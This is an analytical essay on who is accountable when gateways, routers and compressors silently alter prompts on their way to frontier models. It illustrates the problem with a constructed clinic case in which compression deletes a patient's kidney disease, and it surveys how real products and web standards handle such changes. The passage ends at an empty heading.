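# Accountability for middleware that silently rewrites prompts to frontier models

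## The path from a user to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. People usually reach it over the internet, through an interface that a provider operates. Providers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run the model and receive the final request. Many requests first pass through middleware, which is software that sits between the user and the provider and often belongs to a third party. Any program or company in that position is an intermediary. It can shorten a request, translate it, add instructions or pick a different model without the user or the provider knowing.

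Much of this is ordinary service. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, a study of companies that sell access to other firms' models, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count format conversion, stored answers and agreed fallback models as normal operation. A change becomes a problem when it affects the answer, someone relies on that answer, and nobody along the path can tell what happened to the question. In *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), Neumann and Singh argued that auditors of AI systems test the model on its own or the finished application, and skip the "middle layers" between the two. In one of their examples, a physician asks a diagnostic tool a question, unaware that privacy filters, terminology standardisers and knowledge-base lookups all process it before it reaches the model. This is a position paper with hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show how often such layers cause harm. But their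 point that each party typically sees only its own part of the system follows from the way the connections work.

### What a request contains

In the hypothetical example used below, a clinic puts a chat assistant on its website. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that offers an AI application to its staff or customers. A patient who types into the chat box is the user. The patient sees one text box, but the request the clinic's application sends contains much more than what the patient typed.

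Anthropic's developer reference lists the parts of a request. The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation; the clinic writes it, and the patient normally never sees it. The messages alternate between the user and the assistant. The request may also include tool definitions, which describe functions the model can have the application run, such as a search for free appointments. Each definition has a name, a description and a format for its inputs. Settings specify which model to use, how long the answer may be, how much randomness to allow (the "temperature", from 0 to 1) and whether the model may use tools.

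The interface is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of the conversation between requests, so the application resends the earlier turns each time the patient writes something new. An intermediary can therefore trim those turns, including the model's own answers, with every new message.

The parts also differ in priority. OpenAI tells developers that its models put instructions from the application's developer ahead of messages from the end user. An intermediary that edits the system prompt therefore changes the text that takes priority when the two conflict. One that edits the patient's message changes the facts that the instructions apply to.

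Nothing in an ordinary text message sent to the model shows who wrote it. The "user" label marks a role in the conversation, and any software that assembles the request can put any words under it. Anthropic's format has a signature field for blocks of the model's own reasoning, but its text blocks contain only the text, a type label and optional fields for caching and citations. The provider also knows little about the patient. Anthropic offers deployers an optional field for a user identifier and asks them to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. If a message looks oddly short, the provider has no obvious way to ask the patient about it.

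### From the screen to the model

The patient's browser sends the message to the clinic's application, which adds the rest of the prompt, including the system prompt and the earlier turns. The application then sends the full prompt to a gateway, an intermediary that applies an organisation's rules, keys, logging and budgets to its model traffic. The clinic might run the gateway itself or rent it from a vendor.

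The request may next pass through a router, which chooses the model or supplier that receives it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how one common kind works. The router checks the caller's credential, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the answer back as it arrives, and records how many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) the exchange used. The provider sees the router's account and never receives the clinic's own credential.

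Some routers inspect the content of requests much more closely. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes one that scans each request for personal data and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and then selects a model. If the router finds a suitable stored answer, it returns that instead of sending the request to a model. The application sends a standard request with "no awareness of the routing layer".

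A relay is a third-party business that resells or forwards access to a provider's model. The customer pays the relay and can usually inspect the answers and account records, but not what the relay sends onward.

At the end of the path, the provider's servers receive the request and pass it to the model. The text may change here too. Neumann and Singh count changes by the platform among the middle layers, and point to OpenAI's "chain of command", in which the platform's rules outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. The answer returns through the same intermediaries, each of which can read and alter it.

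Few requests pass through all of these stages. A small firm may call the provider directly, and one product often does several of the jobs. The names are also used inconsistently, so what an intermediary does with a request is a better guide to its role than its name. For example, security researchers class LiteLLM, a widely used open-source product, as a router, while its makers call it a gateway.

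### Why organisations buy the middle layers

The most obvious reason to use an intermediary is convenience. Providers use different request formats, so a company that wants to compare or combine their models would otherwise have to write and maintain code for each. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026) reports that Microsoft's gateway now lets an application use one format and converts the requests for different providers. Microsoft extended the gateway to Anthropic's and Google's models at the same time. Real Python's *OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 70 providers through one address and one prepaid balance, and sends requests elsewhere when a provider goes down. Xie and colleagues note that an application can switch providers this way by changing only the address it calls.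 A developer can therefore add an intermediary in an afternoon, with nothing on the patient's screen to show it.

Cost is nearly as important a reason to use a gateway. Microsoft markets its gateway partly on its ability to limit token use, attribute spending to the right team, and reuse stored answers to similar questions. Because providers charge by the token, every word a gateway removes from a request saves money, so deployers and vendors have a standing reason to shorten what users write.

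Larger organisations also want control. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* warns that if each team connects to models in its own way, the organisation has no consistent limits, no infrastructure-level inspection of prompts and answers, and no central audit trail. Microsoft sells a gateway, but a clinic has obvious reasons to want one place where it can block unsafe content and keep a log. A filter can also protect privacy by changing a request before it leaves the clinic's systems, so that the provider never receives the patient's name.

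Wu and colleagues report that people use relays for lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in their region. Of the 20 relays in their sample, ten advertised prices below the official ones and ten charged the same or more. The researchers did not pick the sample at random, so the even split is weak evidence about relays in general, but the ten without lower prices suggest that some customers are paying for something other than a discount.

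This is a large business by any available measure. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, report over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from the software library Docker Hub. That figure overstates the number of users by a wide margin, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft reports more than 2,000 enterprise customers for its gateway's AI features, and the research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on AI gateways will grow by 70.9% in 2027. None of these numbers measures the share of all model requests that pass through an intermediary, which would be the most useful figure.

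### Why encryption does not prevent changes

The padlock in a browser indicates Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts traffic between two computers and exposes any tampering on the way. TLS protects one connection at a time, and a request to a frontier model may cross several. The padlock therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody between the clinic and the model can read or change a patient's message, though the patient might reasonably assume it does.

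*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that governs web traffic, allows a request to pass through intermediaries between the user's software and the final server. With three intermediaries, a message crosses four separate connections. An intermediary that relays messages blindly, without changing them, is called a tunnel. The standard uses "gateway" more broadly than the AI industry does, for an intermediary that acts as the final server towards the sender, translates what it receives, and forwards the result to another server.

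AI gateways and routers of the kind that Xie and colleagues describe work in the second way. The clinic's application opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and checks the gateway's certificate, which is valid because the gateway is the machine the application meant to call. The gateway decrypts the request and holds all of it in plain text, including the system prompt, the patient's message, the tool definitions and the settings. After processing the request, it opens a new encrypted connection to the provider and sends whatever text it then has. Both connections are secure, but neither prevents the gateway from changing the text in between.

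The gateway reads requests without breaking any encryption. It has to read them to translate their format, scan them for personal data or choose a model by subject. An encrypted tunnel through the gateway would protect the text from it, but would also prevent most of the services the customer is paying for.

Neither the provider nor the application can easily notice a change made between them. The provider receives a well-formed request under a valid key. The application receives a plausible answer but cannot tell from outside whether it is the provider's exact response or a substitute, as Xie and colleagues observe of software agents that use routers. Wu and colleagues add that when several intermediaries handle one request, the final answer may show that something went wrong without showing which of them caused it.

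### A constructed case: the clinic's assistant

The clinic's gateway could also use a compressor, a component that shortens requests to save tokens. In this example, the compressor comes from a specialist supplier, not the gateway's vendor. The gateway sends text to the supplier's servers and gets a shorter version back.

A patient with back pain writes the assistant a long message about how the pain began, what a physiotherapist advised, a new mattress and a bad week at work. The patient mentions midway through, "and I have severe kidney disease", and ends by asking how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day. The compressor keeps the passages it scores as relevant to the question and deletes the rest, including the clause about kidney disease. The model receives what looks like a routine question from a healthy adult and gives the ordinary dose. Doctors generally tell people with severe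 kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen. The patient follows the answer for ten days and ends up in hospital with kidney failure.

The case assumes the model would have warned the patient if it had received the full message. If the model would not have done so, the deletion made no difference, and the complaint would be about the model.

Five parties are involved: the patient, the clinic, the gateway vendor, the supplier of the compressor and the model provider. The original request, which is what the patient sent, is still on the screen above the answer and mentions the kidney disease. The provider has only the effective request, which is what reached the model. The gateway is the only place both versions passed through.

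Who made the decision to shorten the message is left open above, and it can go four ways.

- **Variant A.** The gateway vendor switched compression on by default and did not tell the clinic.
- **Variant B.** The clinic switched compression on itself, to reduce its bill, and did not tell its patients.
- **Variant C.** The vendor's rules exempted patients' messages from compression. One of its employees altered the rules without permission.
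- **Variant D.** The gateway forwarded the message intact, and the provider shortened it on its own servers before the model read it. The outside compressor played no part.

The division of labour between vendor and supplier exists in a real product. LiteLLM's *Context Compression (Compresr)* documents a gateway feature that sends selected text to another company, Compresr, whose software deletes the passages it classifies as irrelevant to the query. Neither the application nor the provider connects to Compresr. The feature is off by default, and when it is on, it doesn't change the user's latest message unless an administrator chooses otherwise, so the clinic's accident could happen only if someone deliberately changed the settings. An administrator can turn compression on for a whole team without changing the team's applications, which is close to variant B.

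Variant A has a partial precedent in an earlier version of OpenRouter's *Message Transforms*, which compressed prompts by default for models that accepted only short inputs. OpenRouter documented this, however, while the vendor in variant A discloses nothing.

In all four variants, the model reads the same words and gives the same answer, and the patient suffers the same injury. The variants differ only in whether the vendor, the clinic, a single employee or the provider decided on the deletion and knew what the software was doing. The patient told the assistant everything it needed. Which of the other four parties is accountable for the harm, and does that depend on the variant?

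## How gateways, rewriters and wrappers change a request

Accountability in the clinic case depends partly on who turned on the compressor and who could see what it deleted. Real products differ on both points. Some change nothing until an administrator writes code for them, while others rewrite requests by default. A few let the caller (the program that sent the request, here the clinic's application) see the text that went to the model. Others return only the answer, perhaps with a count of the tokens saved.

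### Hooks

A gateway can run code supplied by its operator (the clinic or a vendor) before it forwards a request. The point where the code attaches is called a hook.

LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* documents a hook that runs just before the call to the model. The hook receives the whole request, may alter any part of it, and returns the version that LiteLLM will send. In one example, a single line replaces the model the caller asked for with "my-new-model". The hook can also return a sentence, which LiteLLM delivers in the format of a model's answer even though no model has received the request.

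The hook runs only if the operator writes the code and names it in a configuration file, and an operator can get this wrong without noticing. In earlier versions of LiteLLM, if the configuration pointed to the wrong kind of object, the gateway started normally and served traffic but never ran the hook, and it produced no error or log entry. A clinic that relied on such a hook to protect patients' messages from compression would have had no warning that the messages were unprotected.

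An application's own developers can do the same thing before a request leaves their server. TanStack's *Middleware*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI applications, lists a hook that can change the messages, system prompts, tools and model options. The hook runs only on the server, so nothing changes in the patient's browser. AI SDK's *Language Model Middleware*, which documents an older version of a similar toolkit from Vercel, gives an example that looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's last message. The model then receives the added text as if the user had typed it.

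### Adding instructions

Kong, a gateway vendor, sells a feature that adds messages to the start or end of a conversation, as its *AI Prompt Decorator Policy* explains. If the caller sends messages A and B, and the operator has set P to go first and X to go last, the model receives P, A, B, X. API7, another vendor, documents the same feature. Operators use these features to set a default system prompt for every application behind the gateway.

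The operator also chooses the role of each added message. Kong's *Create a complex chat history* gives a sample configuration that uses all three roles. Before the real user's message, it adds a system message telling the model that it is a data scientist, a user message asking it to classify some test results, and an assistant message replying that they are neutral. After the real message, it adds another user message telling the model not to mention participants' real names. This is harmless and probably useful, but it attributes to the user a request and an instruction that the user didn't write, and to the model a reply that it didn't give.

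Kong advertises the feature as a way to "manipulate prompts so that they aren't visible to users". It used "steer (and guard)" instead of "manipulate" to describe the plugin's earlier version. Hiding instructions has an ordinary commercial purpose, since few companies want customers to copy them or argue with them. But it also means a patient who gets a strange answer can't tell whether instructions added by the clinic's gateway caused it.

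### Masking personal data

Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes how the company, which sells customer-records software, hides personal details from outside models. Its software uses pattern matching and machine learning to find sensitive data in the prompt, then replaces each item with a label, so that "Jim" becomes "Person_0". The model answers using the labels, and the software restores the original details before the reader sees the answer.

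Once a company has set up Salesforce's AI features, masking is on by default for some kinds of data. Salesforce's *Configure LLM Data Masking Policies* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers, and an administrator can change the list.

Masking can also hide what the question is about. In one of Salesforce's examples, a user asks for help downloading the Amazon app. Amazon is a company name, so the software masks it and the model can't tell which app the user means. In another, the software masks a ten-digit sales order number because it looks like a US phone number. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that the company turned masking off for its agents, which look up records and carry out tasks, because it slowed them down and hid details they needed. Many customers had reported less accurate answers. Salesforce had sold masking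 as a safeguard, so its account of the drawbacks is fairly credible.

Kong offers a similar feature and lets the operator choose between placeholders and substitutes of the same type, such as "Amir" for "John". A placeholder shows the model, and anyone who later reads the provider's records, that something is missing, whereas an invented name looks like part of the original message. The plugin version uses placeholders by default, masks every category it can detect, and restores the originals in the answer.

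Kong's "medical" category covers identifiers such as NHS numbers, not diagnoses, so it would leave any mention of the patient's kidney disease unchanged. But the "date" category covers all dates, including the day a symptom began.

### Shortening long requests

The crudest way to shorten a request is to cut out part of it. When a prompt is too long for a model, OpenRouter can remove or truncate messages from the middle until the rest fits. Its rationale is that models pay less attention to the middle. It first looks for models that can hold at least half the tokens needed for the prompt and answer together. A request that needs 10,000 tokens may therefore go to a model with room for 5,000, and OpenRouter then has to cut the other 5,000. It still shortens prompts by default for models with a limit of 8,192 tokens or less, unless the caller switches this off. For other models, the caller has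 to ask for it; otherwise, an overlong request fails with an error.

A gateway may also cut a request to save money. Merge's *Context Compression* describes a gateway that first strips unneeded characters from structured data, without losing information. If the request is still too long, the gateway removes messages from the middle, but always keeps the system messages and the most recent ones. In its cost-saving mode, this starts once a request passes a target, by default 70% of the model's limit, so the gateway can delete messages that the model had room to read.

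A compressor removes individual words from a prompt. Kong (2025) added one to its gateway in July 2025 and gave cost as the reason. It uses LLMLingua 2. freeCodeCamp's *How to Compress Your Prompts and Reduce LLM Costs* explains that LLMLingua uses a small language model to pick out the words a prompt can do without. The article cites compression of up to 20 times "with negligible accuracy loss". Even if that holds on average, it may not hold for a particular patient's message.

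The gateway's operator decides what to compress and by how much. Kong lets developers tag the sections they want compressed. Without tags, the whole prompt goes to the compressor. The operator can set a ratio, a target length, or different rules for different lengths. The sample settings in Kong's *Control prompt size with the AI Compressor plugin* keep 80% of a message of 20 to 100 tokens and 30% of a longer one. Under those settings, a 90-token message would keep about 72 tokens and a 110-token message about 33, so a patient who wrote the longer message would get less than half as much text through to the model.

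Kong's gateway returns the number of tokens it saved, the number of messages it handled and the time it took. Its usage statistics never include the original or compressed text, so the clinic could learn that a patient's message had lost 50 tokens but not which words were removed.

Kong also supports a second compressor, Headroom, for the long tool results that software agents produce. If Headroom fails, the gateway by default returns an error instead of forwarding the uncompressed request. Headroom also stores the text it has compressed in a conversation and reuses the same shortened version on later turns, because providers charge less for repeated text only when it matches exactly. Anything it deletes early therefore stays deleted. LiteLLM also works with Headroom, but according to LiteLLM's *Prompt Compression (Headroom)*, compression is off unless a caller requests it or the operator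 turns it on for every request.

Some services summarise the conversation. Apertis' *Context Compression* describes one that uses a separate model to do this and keeps the most recent turns intact. Because the summary is newly written, it can introduce mistakes as well as leave things out. Whoever manages the account can turn this on for every request made with a particular key without changing the application's code, so the application's developers might not know about it.

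### Translating and expanding

To translate the patient's message, the operator would have to write code for two of the hooks that LiteLLM documents. Code on the first would translate the message into English before the model received it, and code on the second would translate the answer back. The caller would receive only the answer in the patient's language. A Spanish speaker who writes that he is *intoxicado* may mean that something he ate or took has made him ill, but if the code translates this as "intoxicated", the model will read that he is drunk.

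Expansion adds detail to short requests, and image generators introduced it to a wide audience. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in late 2023, used a language model to expand requests before the image model received them. Developers could not turn this off, but OpenAI's API returned the expanded text in a field named "revised_prompt", so they could compare it with what they had sent.

Google's Gemini drew protests in February 2024 when people who asked for historical figures, including German soldiers of the 1940s, got pictures of people whose ethnicity made no historical sense. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people and blamed tuning that was supposed to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Many critics suspected that a hidden rewriter added ethnic descriptions to short requests. Google's explanation did not settle whether they were right,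 and users had no revised prompt to check. Google brought the feature back later that year.

In 2025 OpenAI still returned a revised prompt when a chat model called its image generator as a tool. However, the Boogu Team, which develops an open-source image generator, writes in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) that the internal practices of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro remain largely undisclosed. LiteLLM includes a "revised_prompt" field in its standard format for image results, but the field is empty in its example for a Google model. This could mean either that the prompt wasn't rewritten or that a rewrite wasn't reported.

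The Boogu Team is more open about its rewriter. The code is public, so whoever runs the system can inspect what the rewriter does. Given the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster", the rewriter specified a dark navy chalkboard, three sections, and drawings of a book, a shopping cart and a rocket, none of which the user had asked for. Most people would probably still prefer the resulting poster. The rewriter also cleans up unsafe requests before the image model receives them.

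The team argues that a good rewriter should leave a clear request essentially unchanged, and criticises others for adding invented details to every prompt. That seems right, but the rewriter still has to judge which requests are clear. The team also found that even a tiny edit can matter, as when adding "and" to a Chinese request for a dragon and a phoenix led the model to draw a markedly different picture. The addition broke up a four-character idiom but did not change the meaning.

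### Splitting one request into several

A wrapper may turn one question into several requests. In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) found it hard to tell from the outside what popular programming libraries were sending to models, so he used a program to intercept and record their web requests.

Husain gave an experimental feature of the library LangChain a puzzle about measuring six litres with two jugs. The feature sent four requests. Two asked for separate ideas, a third told the model to act as a researcher and list the flaws in both, and the fourth asked for a final answer. The third contained a typing error, which made Husain doubt that anyone had tested it. Another library, Guidance, sent seven requests to produce one plan for reading more books.

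A developer has to choose features like these, and both libraries gave some sign of the extra requests, LangChain in its logs and Guidance in its example code. An end user would see only the final answer. Husain's findings are from early 2024 and are weak evidence of how those libraries behave today, but applications still work this way. With TanStack's current toolkit, one user message can lead to a series of model calls, and a hook can change the request before each one. The original request then produces several effective requests, and a mistake in any of them can affect the answer.

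Husain's method shows what leaves the developer's own machine. It can't show what a router does further along.

### Changing settings, tools and models

A gateway can change a model's answer without changing the words of the message, by deleting other parts of the request. Models accept different settings, and by default the gateway LiteLLM reports an error when a request includes one that the chosen model doesn't support. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains how an operator or a caller can have it delete the setting and send the request anyway. In its examples, LiteLLM deletes a requirement about the format of the answer and removes sample inputs from the definitions of the model's tools.

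LangWatch's own gateway is stricter. If a setting only tunes the model and has no equivalent, the gateway drops it, forwards the request and notifies the caller. If the result depends on the setting, the gateway rejects the request and returns the reason. A vendor can evidently disclose a dropped setting without delaying the request.

The model that answers a request may not be the one named to the user. LiteLLM lets an operator display one model name and call another. Its example displays "GPT-3.5" while calling a variant of that model, which is a trivial difference, but the same setting would work for a much cheaper model.

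Intermediaries also fill in settings that the caller left blank. In an example from OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*, an application sends a short greeting and a one-line system prompt to one of Anthropic's models. OpenRouter's outgoing request also contains a limit of 64,000 tokens, a temperature of 1 and a more specific model name. These additions are visible through a debugging option that returns the exact request OpenRouter sent to the provider, apart from details it tries to redact. This is the fullest disclosure any of these products offers, but it works only with streamed responses. OpenRouter also tells developers not to use it in live applications because it may reveal sensitive information.

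OpenRouter also has a lighter option. According to its *Router Metadata*, callers can ask for a list of the plugins that materially altered a request or its answer.

| Feature | Default | Who sets it | Documented way for the caller to see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's pre-call hook | Off | Gateway operator | None, unless the operator adds a notice to the response |
| TanStack's hooks | Off | Application developer | The developer's server can log it; the browser gets the answer |
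| Kong's prompt decorator | Off | Gateway operator | None |
| Salesforce's masking | On for some data types, off for agents | Administrator | None for programs; an audit trail shows the masked text |
| OpenRouter's truncation | On for models with short limits, otherwise off | Caller | Full request in debugging mode; list of plugins on request |
| Kong's compressor | Off | Gateway operator | Token counts, no text |
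| LiteLLM's setting removal | Off; returns an error | Operator or caller | None |

### A 60-word message, before and after

Suppose the clinic's patient had written a shorter message, and the gateway masked it, compressed it and added a system prompt. The compressor keeps 30% of the tokens, the ratio Kong's sample settings apply to longer messages. The token counts are estimates, because models split text into tokens differently, and they exclude the clinic's own system prompt.

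| Stage | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hello, this is Maria Lopez, 07700 900123. My back has hurt ever since I moved house on 3 March. My physiotherapist, Tom Reed, suggested stretching, and I bought a firmer mattress, but it still aches at night. I have severe kidney disease and take no other medicines. How much ibuprofen can an adult safely take in one day? Thank you. | 80 |
| Masked | Hello, this is PERSON_1, PHONE_1. My back has hurt ever since I moved house on DATE_1. My physiotherapist, PERSON_2, suggested stretching, and I bought a firmer mattress, but it still aches at night. I have severe kidney disease and take no other medicines. How much ibuprofen can an adult safely take in one day? Thank you. | 80 |
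| Compressed | back hurt since moved house aches at night. How much ibuprofen can an adult safely take in one day? | 24 |
| With an added system prompt | The compressed message, preceded by: You are the assistant of a family clinic. Be friendly. Answer in at most two sentences and do not ask the patient questions. | 50 |

Masking doesn't save tokens, because the labels use about as many as the details they replace. Compression removes the kidney disease, the one fact that makes the question dangerous. The deletions are based on the clinic case, and a real compressor might have kept the kidney disease and dropped the house move. Kong's sample would apply its milder 80% setting to a message this short, keeping about 64 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for the clause about kidney disease.

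The added system prompt makes the loss worse. A model that received only a bare question about ibuprofen might have asked about kidney trouble, but this one has an instruction not to ask questions. An administrator could defend each setting on its own. About half of the text the model receives now comes from the gateway, yet the whole request is still shorter than the patient's original.

### How layers stack

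When several components handle a request, each usually works on what the previous one produced. TanStack documents this for the hook that changes messages and settings. A later component can't identify which words came from the user and may never receive words that an earlier one removed.

Kong's compressor tutorial combines three features in one gateway. The first looks up passages and inserts them into the user's message, the second compresses them, and the third instructs the model to use only the information in those passages. When the only document loaded is a Wikipedia article about sharks, a user who asks who founded Ravenna gets the reply "no internal data available". The model may well be able to answer from its training, but the user can't tell that an instruction prevented it. If the compressor removed the relevant passage, the same instruction would stop the model from using its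 training to supply the missing information.

Neumann and Singh describe a similar build-up in a hypothetical mental-health chatbot. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A memory component adds recent messages about deadlines, therapeutic guidelines frame the problem as work-related, and a safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. They accept that this may be the right outcome, but testing each component separately would not reveal how a passing remark became a high-priority case.

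One product can contain several such layers. Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching* describes an agent with two independent compression systems. Layers can also belong to different companies. Respan's *Create an OpenRouter chat completion* documents a gateway that sits in front of OpenRouter and returns OpenRouter's answers unchanged. If such a gateway altered a request before forwarding it, OpenRouter's debugging option would show what OpenRouter sent to the provider, but not what the user wrote.

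In the clinic case as first described, the gateway handled both the original and the effective request. Suppose instead that the clinic's gateway only masks names, and another company's router compresses the result. The clinic then has the original message and the masked version, the router company has the masked and compressed versions, and the provider has only the compressed one. No single party has both what the patient wrote and what the model received, so comparing them would require records from two companies.

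Those records may not exist. Kong's sample settings for its compressor turn off text logging, and Salesforce has agreements under which outside providers keep none of the data it sends. Both choices protect privacy, but they can mean that when the patient reaches hospital, the only surviving copy of the question is the original on the patient's screen, which never reached the model.

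## When a change counts as a silent rewrite

Almost every gateway changes something in the requests it handles, and most of those changes wouldn't interest anyone at the clinic. A useful definition has to exclude these routine changes but still cover the deleted mention of kidney disease. A silent rewrite is a change of content between the original request and the effective request, made without notice to at least one affected party. Both parts of this definition need clarifying, because "a change of content" could mean any altered character or only an altered meaning, and the clinic may know about a change when the patient doesn't.

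### Exact equality

The strictest standard is that the provider receives exactly what the sender sent. Xie and colleagues' definition of a faithful relay applies this standard to the request body, and also requires that the client accept exactly the response the provider returned. They wrote the definition for a router that proves to its clients which code it runs. Even that router replaces the credential and filters the headers, so for requests, the definition covers only the body.

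A computer can check this standard without understanding the message. But a gateway that converts requests from one provider's format to another's always fails it, even if the patient's sentences arrive intact. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed records of what happens to a request, describes other harmless changes: gateways attach tracing labels and routing hints, and fill in documented defaults.

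Guan's design relaxes the requirement that the two versions of the request be equal. It puts both into a standard form, which removes differences in spacing, field order and number format, such as 1 versus 1.0. The client then chooses whether the whole request must match, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If the client lists the fields that must match, the record also covers which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't quietly fill in a setting that the clinic left blank. The clinic could list the system prompt, messages, tools and temperature, and leave the gateway free to attach any label.

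That removes most false alarms, though correcting a patient's spelling of "ibuprofen" would still raise one. The comparison also has to extend to the text that reaches the model. In variant D, the provider receives the whole message and shortens it afterwards, so b′ equals b even though the mention of kidney disease never reaches the model.

### The same meaning

The web standard edited by Fielding has a looser test. It calls a proxy "transforming" if its changes go beyond routine processing and would be significant to the sender, or might matter to someone who receives the message later. In a 2011 debate over the standard's wording, the software developer Poul-Henning Kamp wanted a firmer line. He argued that a proxy could convert an image to another format, but that a program that translates texts or removes offensive passages is no longer a proxy.

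A change should be judged by its significance to the sender, but software can't measure that directly, so engineers tend to measure how similar the two texts are. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tried three embedding models on short medical phrases. "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97.

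Omissions are harder still. Leaving aside the names and the phone number, the 60-word message from Maria Lopez makes seven points: her back has hurt since she moved house, her physiotherapist suggested stretching, she bought a firmer mattress, it still aches at night, she has severe kidney disease, she takes no other medicines, and she wants to know how much ibuprofen is safe. Suppose a gateway summarises it like this:

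> Back pain since moving house on 3 March. Physiotherapist advised stretching; has bought a firmer mattress; still aches at night. Takes no other medicines. How much ibuprofen can an adult safely take in one day?

Six of the seven points survive, so the summary would score 86% and pass a test with a pass mark of 80%. The summary is otherwise good, but losing the seventh point puts her in hospital.

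*A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* (2026), a study of computer-written heart-scan reports, sets a better target for a measure, which should ignore paraphrase and react strongly when a critical clinical fact disappears. The researchers removed key information at random, in amounts ranging from none to all of it, and their measure's score fell in proportion. A proportional score still isn't enough for the clinic, because losing one fact out of twenty would lower it by about 5%, whether that fact was about the mattress or the kidneys.

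Using a language model to make the comparison doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of having a model check a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. It used 500 pairs of notes in which one note had a single error and its twin did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from its twin when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A gateway might do better because a short chat message is easier to check than a whole consultation, but I would not expect it to do well enough to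 rely on.

Someone also has to decide which facts on the list matter. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. The clinic would probably have to write such a rubric itself, with diagnoses, allergies and current medicines at the top.

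### The same behaviour

A third approach is to judge a change by its effect on the model's output, regardless of how much the text changed. LiteLLM relies on this standard when it says that customers of its Compresr feature get "the same answers at a fraction of the input tokens".

Models choose their words partly at random, so a fair comparison requires sending each version many times and counting how often an important outcome occurs. Let p be the share of answers to the full message that warn about kidney disease, and p′ the share of answers to the shortened one that do. The two versions are equivalent for this purpose if |p − p′| is below an agreed margin. Shares of 95% and 5%, for example, would differ by more than any reasonable margin.

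Silent rewrites include changes that leave a prompt's meaning alone, such as deleting a temperature setting. Rewording matters too, because it can change how risky a prompt seems. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defence against disguised harmful requests that restates each prompt five times in plainer words. The rewriter may not add any objective, action, entity or intention, and the defence uses the shifts in perceived risk between versions.

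A change in the model's behaviour is a poor definition on its own, though. The same edit could pass with one model and fail with another, and testing every request would mean sending the full text, which the compressor is meant to avoid. This definition also excuses deletions that happen not to affect the answer. Even if the model would have recommended the ordinary dose after reading the full prompt, the gateway still removed a fact that the patient had supplied. Whether that deletion caused the injury is a separate question.

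A change is a rewrite if it alters the meaning of what someone put into the request, or if it could be expected to change how the model behaves. Tests on a sample of requests can establish the expected behaviour in advance. Format conversion and tracing labels change neither the meaning nor the expected behaviour, so they are not rewrites. An accurate translation keeps the meaning, but it is still a rewrite if the model is known to treat the two languages differently.

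A request has several authors, so each part is compared separately. The patient's message is compared with what the model receives as the patient's message, and the clinic's system prompt with what the model receives as the clinic's. Software is bad at detecting omissions, so it seems reasonable to treat any deletion from a user's own words as a rewrite unless whoever made the deletion can show that nothing significant was lost.

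### Silent towards whom

A change can be silent towards one party and obvious to another. These are the main combinations in the clinic's case:

| Patient knows | Clinic knows | Provider knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Variant A: the vendor switches compression on by default and tells nobody |
| No | Yes | No | Variant B: the clinic switches it on to save money |
| Yes | Yes | No | The clinic tells patients that it replaces their names with invented ones |
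| Yes | No | No | The patient installs a browser extension that tidies up whatever they type |
| No | No | Yes | Variant D: the provider shortens the message on its own servers |

Variant C looks like variant A from outside, except that the vendor's managers don't know either. Only the employee who altered the rules does.

In four of the five rows, the provider doesn't know about the change, because requests don't normally show who wrote which words, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) also points out. This isn't always a fault, since masking a name is meant to keep it from the provider. Calling a change "silent" is therefore only informative if we also say who didn't know about it and what they were relying on. The patient, for example, was relying on the assistant having read the message.

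Internet engineers debated much the same question about services that would filter, translate or adapt web content in transit. *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (Floyd and Daigle, 2002) sets out the views of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's design. The board wanted explicit permission from at least one end of the connection, either the user or the publisher. It also thought that one side's permission was not enough to protect the integrity of the data, and that the other side needed a way to detect what the intermediary was doing. It was less sure how far publishers needed that help when a service changed a user's request, and left this to be decided service by service.

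Fielding's standard, twenty years later, presumes that whoever chose a transforming proxy wants its transformations, whether that is the client or the "client organization". This fits variant B, where the clinic chose both the gateway and the compression. The presumption is weak in variant A, because the clinic chose the gateway without knowing about the compression. The patient didn't choose anything in either variant. The standard also warns that transformations can cause trouble in critical uses, such as medical imaging.

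### What counts as telling someone

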